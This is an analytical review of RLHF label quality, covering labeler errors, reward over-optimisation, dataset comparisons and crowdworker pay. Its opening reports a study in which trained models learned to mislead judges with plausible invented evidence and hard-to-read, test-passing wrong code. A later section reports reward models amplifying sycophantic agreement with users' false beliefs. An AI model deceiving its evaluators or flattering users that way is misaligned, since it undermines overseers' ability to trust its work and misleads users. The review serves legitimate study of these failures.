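People approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the judges wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's, but the judges mistook only the trained model's program for a correct one.

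On the question task, the average wrong answer at first convinced fewer than half the judges, but later convinced about two thirds. A majority vote would have rejected many of the earlier wrong answers and accepted many of the later ones.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training setup may explain much of the result. They explain in their full account, on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, that the reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was correct. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, which was too little to answer 86–88% of the questions. So the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

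The critics repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with a newer model, the full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

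The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about judges who can't check what they are judging. A reward model without the passage is in much the same position as a labeler who hasn't read it, and the human judges weren't much better off. At the reading speed of OpenAI's book labelers, 5,000 tokens would take about 20 minutes to read, and the judges had three minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't include a group with more time, so their experiment can't show how many of the mistakes a longer limit would have prevented.

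### Inconsistent and strained labelers

Inconsistent labelers' mistakes may not cancel out, even though they look random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that many labels don't reflect real preferences, looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once. In PRISM, one person had given the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, one person gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 out of 100 and a reworded version 0.

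The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters, but the analysis gives it as the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

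Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively, but the way people use the scale could explain at least part of the gap. Someone who clicks at random on a 100-point scale averages 50, which is too low for a dangerous prompt, and someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Some verdicts would also have changed no matter which raters the team dropped, because a close vote is less stable with fewer people. Whatever its cause, the gap would remain if the team collected more ratings from the same mixture of people. The team leaves open whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, and the consistent raters could be consistently too strict.

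Working conditions might bias many labelers in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that labelers under prolonged stress come to prefer responses that comfort the user immediately and without reservation. People who work for the same company, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material, could all develop this preference at the same time.

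The idea that strain from distressing prompts makes labelers favor comforting responses is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. In an illustrative example, if 20% of labels come from strained labelers, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting response, that response's share of all labels rises by 3 points, however many labels the developer buys. The evidence cited for strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers look at violent and abusive material all day. Nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels. The most direct test would check whether labelers' choices drift as they see more distressing prompts, but it requires records that AI companies and their suppliers keep private.

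### How policy training magnifies a shared error

The more a developer trains a policy against a reward model, the more the policy produces outputs that the reward model overrates, a problem called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues measured it by training several policies on an early version of their reward model, varying the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

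Labelers could see that those summaries were bad, so a developer could collect new comparisons of them and correct the reward model. New comparisons won't correct an error that the labelers share, because the labelers will also approve of the outputs of a policy that exploits it.

Errors that labellers share are also easier for a policy to exploit. If labellers favour confident answers, the policy can raise its reward on almost every prompt by sounding more confident. Random errors instead lead the reward model to overrate outputs that have little in common.

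A standard formula shows how large the effect can get. In the ideal case, policy training changes the odds of producing one output instead of another to

new odds = old odds × e^(w × d),

where d is the first output's lead in score and w is the strength of training, which rises as the developer weakens the penalty for drifting. Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in a misleading cue and the starting policy writes each half the time. The table shows how often the trained policy would write the version with the cue.

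| Share of labels for the version with the cue | Lead in score | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | 99% |

At w = 1 the policy reproduces the labelers' bias exactly, and at higher values of w it exaggerates that bias. The first row uses the 3-point shift from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, which is small enough for most quality checks to miss.

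In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the same formula to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

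A model then wrote several responses to each prompt, and the one the reward model scored highest was chosen. On prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, choosing from more responses made the chosen one more likely to agree with the false belief. On the other prompts, it made agreement less likely. So stronger selection can improve or damage a policy, depending on whether the reward model rewards agreement with false beliefs.

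The experiment involved no new human judgments, so it doesn't show how much of the lean came from labellers. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers allowed for truthfulness. They also suspect that the bias is worse when people label responses to their own prompts, because they may hold the false belief themselves. If so, having someone else label the responses would be an inexpensive remedy, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test it.

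We can't predict the effect of training only from how often labelers favour the agreeing response. Suppose they pick it 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is outstanding. The agreeing response wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average lead in score is slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ −0.09). Light training would then make the policy agree less, because labelers' strong preference for the outstanding corrections outweighs their mild bias against the rest.

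A developer who knows about a bias can correct the reward without buying new labels. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. This approach also can't correct a bias that nobody has noticed.

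### When care adds a shared error

In the opening example, careful labels approach 100% accuracy because the reference judgments are assumed to be right. In a real project, those judgments may be the researchers' own preferences, which training passes on to every labeler.

Suppose untrained labelers choose a brief answer over a thorough one 60% of the time. The researchers prefer thorough answers, and after training, 90% of labelers choose the thorough one. Accuracy, measured against the researchers' preference, rises from 40% to 90%. The reward model would have scored the brief answer 0.4 higher than the thorough one, but now scores it 2.2 lower, and policy training will magnify this difference as readily as any other bias. If users prefer brief answers, the careful labels have made the policy worse for them.

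Stiennon and colleagues conceded that researchers' judgments are probably the wrong standard where people disagree about what a model should do. This is less of a problem when the labels concern facts, because a labeler who learns to check dates before trusting a confident answer has gained a skill, even if the researcher who taught it has strong opinions.

Pairs with a checkable answer show most clearly whether training corrected labelers' mistakes or imposed the researchers' opinions. A developer can run the program, look up the date or find the passage in the source. If trained and untrained labelers disagree on 100 such pairs and the trained ones are right on 85, the training has mostly corrected mistakes. That result applies only to the kind of judgment the developer checked, because training that improved labelers' fact-checking could also have passed on the researchers' taste in tone.

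For pairs that no fact can settle, the developer can give untrained labelers the repeat check from the first section, and also swap the order of the outputs or reword the prompt. Labelers whose choices change probably had no settled view for training to override. If labelers keep choosing the output that the researchers reject, training may be replacing a real preference.

A labeler who gives the same answer every time can still be wrong, or may be reading the instructions differently from other labelers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. The developer needs to ask labelers how they understood the question before treating their disagreement as a difference in values.

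A stronger test is to have two teams train separate groups of labelers. Both teams start from the same short statement of the goal, but they write their own instructions and don't see each other's labels. If both groups come to prefer the same alternative to the untrained labelers' choice, one team's taste is unlikely to be the reason. If each group agrees with its own trainers but not with the other group, the trainers have probably imposed their views. OpenAI's 2020 project can't provide this evidence, because one team set the standard for all its labelers.

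The two teams should have different backgrounds, since people from the same company or profession may share the same opinions. For advice to patients, doctors could train one team and patients the other. If the teams still disagree after checking the facts and agreeing on what the instructions mean, more labels from either team will only measure that team's view more precisely.

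## Do small, carefully labelled datasets beat large ones in practice?

Since 2024, small datasets with careful labels have often beaten much larger ones. But they usually also had newer outputs and different prompts, and some took nearly as many human judgments as the datasets they beat.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how public preference datasets developed in stages. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic had crowd workers compare outputs from a few early chatbots, with limited quality control. UltraFeedback's labels came instead from GPT-4, which was more accurate than poorly supervised crowd workers but tends to prefer its own style. NVIDIA went back to people for its HelpSteer datasets and spent more on each label. This account comes from NVIDIA researchers, who have a reason to favour their company's approach.

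| Dataset | Size | Who judged | Judgments per item | Agreement | Time and cost per label | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | About 160,000 comparisons | Crowd workers | 1 | 63% with Anthropic's researchers | – | 44.8 (harmlessness part only) |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Over 1 million comparisons | People working for Meta | – | – | – | – |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 240,000 rated responses | GPT-4 | 1 | – | – | 68.8 |
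| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 21,362 rated responses, in 10,681 pairs | About 1,000 people in the US | 3.4 on average | κ = 0.79 after filtering | – | 63.6 |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | 40,476 comparisons | Over 6,400 people, some of them specialists | 3 to 5 | κ = 0.89 after filtering | – | 68.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | 26 million comparisons, under 500,000 of them checked by people | Fewer than 20 trained people, plus AI judges | – | – | 10 seconds to 5 minutes, $0.10 to $0.70 | 85.8 |

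A dash means no figure is known. For the last column, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset with the recipe they used for their own Skywork-Reward-V2, and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. They used only the part of HH-RLHF in which workers chose the less harmful reply. A model learns little about helpfulness from that part, so 44.8 is not a fair score for the whole dataset.

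Meta never released its Llama 2 comparisons, so outsiders can't test them. Shen and colleagues cite Meta's finding that reward model accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million examples, a total that presumably included data from outside Meta. More labels evidently kept helping, but this doesn't show whether fewer, better labels would have helped more.

### How NVIDIA made HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 has the best-documented quality control of these datasets. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe it in *HelpSteer2*:

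1. The team took most of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. It removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English, because its labellers couldn't judge them, and spread the rest over about 1,000 topics.
2. Labellers saw two responses per prompt, instead of the four in the first HelpSteer, so that they had less to keep in mind. They rated one response and then the other, on a five-point scale, for helpfulness and four other qualities.
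3. At least three people rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. The average was 3.41 people, so about a fifth of the responses needed the extra two.
4. While the work went on, the team and its supplier, Scale AI, clarified the instructions for awkward cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.
5. The team kept only the three ratings closest to one another.
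6. At least two people at Scale AI reviewed each rating. The company also ran automatic checks and removed ratings from labellers it didn't trust or who often disagreed with the others.
7. The team dropped any prompt whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples.

By the end, the team and Scale AI had thrown out about half of the ratings. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted form of Cohen's kappa (κ), rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after the last step. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The weighting makes large disagreements count much more than small ones.

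Some of that rise would have happened even if nobody had become more accurate. If five people choose between two outputs by tossing coins, at least three must make the same choice, so keeping the three closest labels would produce perfect agreement. Keeping the closest labels also raises agreement on a scale with more points, but by less.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to HelpSteer2, shows how much filtering can raise measured agreement without any labeller changing an answer. It released direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses, which the same labelling project had collected on a seven-option scale. Agreement on the raw comparisons was only 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, and to 0.878 after the team also removed pairs whose average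 was a tie.

This selection may still have improved the data, because a label that differs sharply from four others is often a mistake. But it also removes pairs on which careful people disagree, and only 7,118 comparisons remained. The kappa of 0.88 or 0.89 therefore describes the data after its makers removed most of the disagreement. It isn't comparable to HH-RLHF's 63%, which is a plain agreement rate on unfiltered choices.

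### A small dataset can have a large budget

Because of all this checking, a dataset's size is a poor guide to how much work went into it. HelpSteer2 contains about 64,000 ratings if each response kept three. The project threw out about half of its ratings, so it must have collected around 128,000. Each labeller rated both responses in a pair, so those ratings amount to about 64,000 judgments of a pair, or six for every pair in the finished dataset. With the same effort, labellers could have judged 64,000 pairs once each, about as many as OpenAI collected for its 2020 summarization project. This estimate doesn't include the reviewers' time.

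HelpSteer3 is a quarter the size of HH-RLHF, but it has at least three judgments per comparison, for a total of at least 121,000 human judgments to HH-RLHF's roughly 160,000. HelpSteer3's labellers also had to write a sentence or two explaining each choice, and they needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. HelpSteer3 almost certainly cost more, so when it produces a better reward model than HH-RLHF, this is probably not a case of a smaller budget beating a larger one.

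### Four datasets, one base model

The HelpSteer2 team trained the same 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama 3, separately on four datasets. One of these, Open Assistant, is a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The last column gives results on older test sets, which the team left out of the overall score.

| Training data | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard category | Older test sets |
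| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 80.3% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 54.6% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 59.7% | 67.7% |

Chat-Hard tests whether a reward model can tell a very good response from a merely good one. The model scored above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2 and below 60% when trained on any of the other datasets here. Wang and colleagues cite these results as evidence that noisy labels limit reward models' performance.

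The training method and base model can't easily explain a gap of 15 points between HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF. The follow-up project trained models on the HelpSteer2 responses in many ways, including some that taught the model to write out a justification, and overall RewardBench scores ranged from 86.1% to 94.1%. Training on the HelpSteer2 ratings with the newer Llama 3.1 Instruct as the base, instead of Llama 3, added 3.6 points. A difference in base model can therefore skew comparisons between papers, but all four models in the table started from the same base.

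Differences in the prompts and outputs are harder to rule out as explanations. HH-RLHF's outputs came from early chatbots, while HelpSteer2's came from a mixture of models with up to 340 billion parameters, plus some human writers. A reward model trained only on mediocre answers has little chance to learn what separates a good answer from an excellent one, however accurate the labels. Shen and colleagues also found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be much more alike than those in an UltraFeedback pair.

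NVIDIA trained the labellers for the first HelpSteer dataset, made them pass a test assignment and reviewed their work, yet the dataset did worse overall than HH-RLHF. HelpSteer had one rating per response, outputs from a single model, and prompts only from business tasks such as summarizing a document. NVIDIA changed all three for HelpSteer2, so the 23-point improvement can't be credited to the extra ratings alone.

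Which dataset does better depends on the test. On the older test sets in the last column of the table, HH-RLHF moves ahead of HelpSteer2, but by only 2.3 points. Those test sets include comparisons from the HH-RLHF project itself, and a reward model has an advantage on a test that resembles its training data.

RewardBench has faults. In some of its mathematics questions, the right answer is always in one format and the wrong answer in another. GPT-4 also decided which response was correct for some Chat-Hard pairs, which Wang and colleagues say favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. The second fault would have put HelpSteer2 at a disadvantage, so it can't explain the dataset's lead.

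### When the larger dataset wins

One result appears to favour small datasets strongly. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (July 2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained one set of models on HelpSteer2's roughly 20,000 rated responses and another on UltraFeedback's 240,000. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, training on HelpSteer2 gave a RewardBench score of 55.8%, compared with 50.6% for UltraFeedback. They cite this in an appendix as a reason to value human ratings.

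With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, UltraFeedback leads by 76.3% to 66.0% in the same table. The larger model's result deserves more weight, because the small model apparently failed to learn from either dataset. It scored 50.6% with one, which is no better than guessing, and 55.8% with the other, which is not much better.

The same paper includes a cleaner test of quantity, which shows that more labels still help when the kind of label stays the same. Its baseline reward models were trained on either 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from one mixed collection, Unified-Feedback. The tenfold increase raised the smaller model's score from 64.2% to 68.2% and the larger model's from 68.5% to 76.3%. These gains equal 1.2 and 2.3 points per doubling of the data, at least as much as the 1.1 points OpenAI measured in 2020.

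Liu and colleagues' tests of public datasets also support large datasets more strongly than the HelpSteer papers do. In the first table, UltraFeedback scores slightly higher than HelpSteer3 and about five points higher than HelpSteer2. HelpSteer3 beat HelpSteer2 by 4.6 points with about four times as many comparisons and similar annotator agreement, though it also added code, science and 13 languages other than English.

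The choice of benchmark also matters in those tests. A set of 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena averaged 61.7, below HelpSteer2. But on the one benchmark made from Chatbot Arena votes, it scored 69.4, higher than any other public dataset. Quick votes from a website's casual visitors may therefore be the best data available for predicting what those visitors will like.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. At every dataset size they tried, UltraFeedback did best on RewardBench's chat category, HH-RLHF on reasoning, and SafeRLHF on safety. As few as 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. I think this is more because SafeRLHF is about safety than because it was labelled carefully.

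### Skywork: 12 million pairs that added nothing

The Skywork project avoids some of these problems because it compared checked and unchecked versions of the same data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Nearly all the comparisons contained AI-written text, and their existing labels varied widely in quality.

The work had two stages. In the first, trained people labelled a set of "gold" pairs under a strict protocol. AI judges labelled a larger "silver" set, and for each pair they saw up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. It then looked for new pairs similar to those the model had got wrong and sent them for labelling. The team repeated this cycle eight times.

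No people took part in the second stage. The team trained a separate reward model on the gold labels and kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. That left 26 million pairs.

The human part was small. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, with unpaid help from the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, these labels would have cost about $8,000 to $82,000, not counting the researchers' time or the AI judges.

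In an early version of the project with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs left the reward model no better than the team's initial model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on just 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The result cost more than the 290,000 figure suggests. Those pairs were the first part of a training run on the whole checked mixture, so their quality depended on all the human labels and on reward models that had been through every round. A developer couldn't have got the same pairs by paying to check 290,000 randomly chosen ones.

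### How much of the gain came from people?

The team repeated the first stage without human guidance. This time, a reward model and AI judges selected which pairs to keep, and the judges were given no human-labelled examples. The table gives average benchmark scores after eight rounds.

| How the team treated the pairs | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Used them unchecked | 72.2 |
| Filtered them automatically | 74.2 |
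| Filtered them with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered them automatically, then added rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 74.5 |
| Filtered them with human guidance, then added rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Automatic filtering gained 2.0 points and filtering with human guidance gained 6.8, so about 70% of the improvement depended on people. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs added 4 more points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. Filtering can only help if it finds the labels that are wrong, and the AI judges weren't good enough at that without human examples.

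People alone couldn't have checked 26 million pairs, though, because at 3,000 labels a week it would have taken them more than 160 years. The human labels had such a large effect because the team used them to guide an automated process. The team didn't report how well a reward model trained only on the gold labels would have scored on the benchmarks.

A smaller experiment compared three levels of care in human labelling. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of response pairs, and the team used each set to improve a reward model that initially scored 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. It rose by 1.1 when they also saw AI-written notes on the type of task and what a good answer would need. It rose by 3.2 with the full protocol, which added search engines and AI assistants for checking facts and running code.

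This is the closest these projects come to a direct test of quick labels against careful ones. The team had checked beforehand that the three sets produced reward models within 0.6 points of one another, so the 2.8-point difference between 0.4 and 3.2 is probably real, but the difference between 0.4 and 1.1 may not be. At the rate OpenAI measured, gaining 2.8 points would take about two and a half doublings of the data, or nearly six times as many labels. The paper doesn't report how long each method took. The full protocol was an excellent use of labelling time if it took three times as long per label, but a poor one if it took ten times as long.

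The "human care" in this experiment also included a lot of AI help. Liu and colleagues relabelled their gold pairs by several methods and counted how often each matched the original answers:

| Method | Pairs with an objective answer | Subjective pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human curation and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

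People without AI tools did worse than the combined methods, mostly on questions with an objective answer, where a search or a test run can determine which answer is right. The people who gave the original answers had used AI tools, so this comparison favours the methods most like theirs.

The checked data may have looked better than it would in ordinary use, because the annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and benchmarks are full of pairs like that. Liu and colleagues suspect that this match explains part of the gain. However, there is some evidence that the new reward models are also better for training. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of several reward models, it averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 31.6 with their previous one of about the same size.

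Human labellers may also be less necessary now. By the end of the project, the AI judges combined scored 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, matching the finished 8-billion-parameter reward model. The team couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models for large-scale automatic filtering, and those models are now much cheaper and better.

### What $1,000 buys

Unlike these projects, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared datasets of equal cost, with AI-made comparisons as the cheaper option. It priced a human comparison at $1.30 and an AI-made one at about 1 cent for chatbot replies and 2 cents for summaries of Reddit posts. So $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI-made comparisons of chatbot replies.

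To make the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and two responses to each, and a larger model picked the better one. The team then trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with direct preference optimization. The team tried budgets from $100 to $1,000 for both kinds, plus $13,000 for human data, enough for 10,000 comparisons. An AI judge compared each trained model's responses with reference responses.

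At every budget up to $1,000, the AI-made data matched or beat the human data. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. One model's win rate on chatbot replies fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000. Models trained on HelpSteer3 barely improved until the $13,000 budget, when two of the three passed the best result from AI-made data. On summaries, human data never matched the AI-made data. One model's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human comparisons, and reached only 53% with 12,000.

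The human price of $1.30 per pair is a rough estimate. It comes from an Anthropic project in which crowd workers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, and the team applied it to every human dataset. Three to five people judged each pair in HelpSteer3, so $1.30 would be only 26 to 43 cents per judgment. The real cost was probably higher, which would make human data look worse at small budgets and move the point where it catches up well beyond $13,000.

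The AI-made data could have cost even less. The judge voted 32 times on each pair, and those votes accounted for about 99% of the cost of the chatbot data. A single vote matched the majority 92% of the time, so most of the money went on repeat votes that usually didn't change the label.

The results also depend on an AI judge that may have the same biases as the AI that labelled the data. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task, and the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but 50 comparisons per task are too few to detect a modest bias.

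### Why Reddit votes failed in one study and helped in another

Models trained on SHP, another human dataset, did worse than their untrained versions in all three cases. SHP is built from votes on Reddit comments, and one comment counts as preferred over another if it was posted later but still scored higher. Models trained on HH-RLHF did better than those trained on SHP but worse than those trained on HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from the same source as HH-RLHF.

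Banerjee and colleagues suggest several reasons. Reddit votes reflect humour, early visibility and a community's habits as well as helpfulness, while HelpSteer3's labellers worked from written guidelines. SHP's responses are also forum comments, which don't read like a chatbot's replies. The team tried keeping only four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post, and pairs in which one comment had more than twice the other's score, but this didn't help.

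The second reason may matter more. The models began by imitating the chosen responses, so a model trained on SHP learned to write like a Reddit commenter before the votes had any effect. HelpSteer3's chosen responses came from capable chatbots, some much larger than the models being trained. Even with perfect labels, SHP would have been at a disadvantage. The experiment measures the value of whole datasets, which depends only partly on label quality.

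WorldPM, discussed in the fourth section, used forum votes differently. Wang and colleagues used the votes to train reward models, which only had to score the answers and so never learned to write like forum users.

The team then trained these models further on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 ordinary preference samples. Starting from the forum data improved results across seven benchmarks, by more than 5% on many of the important subtasks. Quick votes were useful there as a first stage, before training the model on a smaller number of labels that reflected what its developers wanted.

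WorldPM and Skywork used noisy data at different stages of training, which may explain why WorldPM benefited from it while Skywork's 12 million unchecked pairs were useless. Skywork added its pairs to a reward model that had already learned from a good starting set, so the model had less left to learn from them, whereas WorldPM trained on the noisy data first. Liu and colleagues also see partial agreement between the projects, since more data did not improve WorldPM's performance on subjective preferences. A developer with access to millions of free votes should therefore try them early in training, test the result on the judgments that matter to its users, and save the careful labels for afterwards.

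## How do selection, training and pay affect label quality?

A developer can also raise accuracy without adding time to every label, by changing who does the labelling and how it pays them.

A hiring test can improve accuracy enough to make up for the labels it uses. In an invented example, half the applicants would label with 85% accuracy and half with 65%. Each judges 40 test pairs with known answers, and the developer hires those who get at least 30 right. About 97% of the better applicants pass, as do 12% of the weaker ones. Average accuracy is 83% among those hired, compared with 75% without the test. By the exchange rate for random errors, each of their labels is worth 1.7 labels from an untested workforce. The developer tests nearly two applicants per hire, which uses about 73 labels. The gain in accuracy makes up for these once the new labeler has judged about 100 pairs.

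### OpenAI's screening test

For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening test. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the answers with their own. The researchers also graded applicants' replies to a few delicate prompts out of 7, and asked them for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The team looked for about 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking and a grade of 6 for the replies, but made the final choice subjectively. During onboarding, new labelers received detailed instructions and had access to a shared chat room like the one OpenAI had used in 2020.

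The team also hired a second group of labelers from the same suppliers to check whether people who had produced no training data liked the finished models. These held-out labelers took no screening test, yet they agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the screened labelers.

That gap is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that screening made labels worse. The held-out labelers probably judged easier pairs, since most training comparisons were between outputs of similar models, while the final evaluations compared InstructGPT with much weaker ones. The instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first during training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. To measure the effect of screening, OpenAI would have had to give both groups the same pairs and check their choices against a reference judgment.

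In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of those four groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of the fifth group 69.6% of the time. At the rate OpenAI reported in 2020, it would take about two and a half doublings of the data to raise accuracy by that much. So a reward model partly learns the habits of the people a developer hires, though the experiment can't show whose habits were better.

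Unscreened workers can be much worse than OpenAI's held-out group. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people and language models could tell if "they" meant one person or several, and had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 crowd workers coding tasks from 14 published papers. The workers consistently agreed with the human coders less often than those coders agreed with one another.

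*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* also hired people locally, who were right 80.8% of the time. The crowd workers still cost less per correct answer, at $59.82 per hundred. But cost per correct answer is a poor measure of value, because someone who flips a coin on a two-way question also gets half the answers right. The crowd workers cost $40.98 per hundred answers, right or wrong, which implies that they were right about 69% of the time. If the question had two equally likely answers, one local answer would be worth about 2.8 crowd answers, so the local workers would be the better buy at up to about 2.8 times the price per answer.

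### Paying for speed, for hours or for accuracy

A labeller paid 10 cents per pair makes $6 an hour by spending a minute on each pair and $18 an hour by spending 20 seconds. Hourly pay removes that reason to rush, but labellers still earn the same whether or not they are careful.

Higher pay doesn't reliably improve label quality. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that workers on Mechanical Turk did more tasks when paid more, but not better work. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated. The form of payment mattered more than the amount, as workers who had to complete a quota did better work for less money than workers paid for each piece.

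In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues tested bonuses for quality. They hid 20 spelling mistakes in an article and randomly assigned 1,000 workers to different payment terms. The table shows the results for workers who had no guarantee that the researchers would accept their work.

| Terms | Average pay | Mistakes found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 cents | $0.50 | – |
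| 50 cents, plus $1 for everyone | $1.50 | 1.3 more |
| 50 cents, plus $1 for finding 75% of what other workers found | $0.97 | 1.3 more |

In Ho and colleagues' study, a higher flat rate did improve the work. They think this was because workers feared rejection and weren't sure how many mistakes they had to find. Workers on the basic rate found 1.5 fewer mistakes when the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one. In earlier studies, the task was often easy or the instructions made the expected standard clearer, so extra pay had less room to improve the work.

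The conditional bonus produced the same improvement for less money, but it still nearly doubled the cost. Finding 1.3 more mistakes out of 20 is a gain of 6.5 percentage points. If a bonus raised the accuracy of preference labels by the same amount, from 70% to 76.5%, each label would be worth 1.76 times as much but cost 1.94 times as much.

A 5-cent bonus had almost no effect. The same was true of a $1 bonus for finding everything other workers had found, perhaps because some people gave up. Bonuses also worked when people had to spot differences between pictures. They had no clear effect on transcribing speech in heavy accents, even though workers got only 75% of the words right and had room to improve. On that task, people who took longer did no better. Ho and colleagues suggest first running a small pilot at a flat rate, and offering a bonus only if the workers who spend more time also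 do better work.

By that test, bonuses should help when labelers can check a preference pair by looking up a date or running a program, but are less likely to help when they have checked everything and still can't tell which of two poems is better.

When nobody knows the right answers, a developer could pay labelers for agreeing with each other instead. Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tested 14 incentive schemes in an experiment, and one of the two most effective punished workers who disagreed with others. Workers under that scheme averaged almost half a correct answer more than the control group's 2.08, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). The scheme is risky for preference labels because, if most labelers are swayed by a confident tone, those who aren't will lose pay.

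### Checks that can support a bonus

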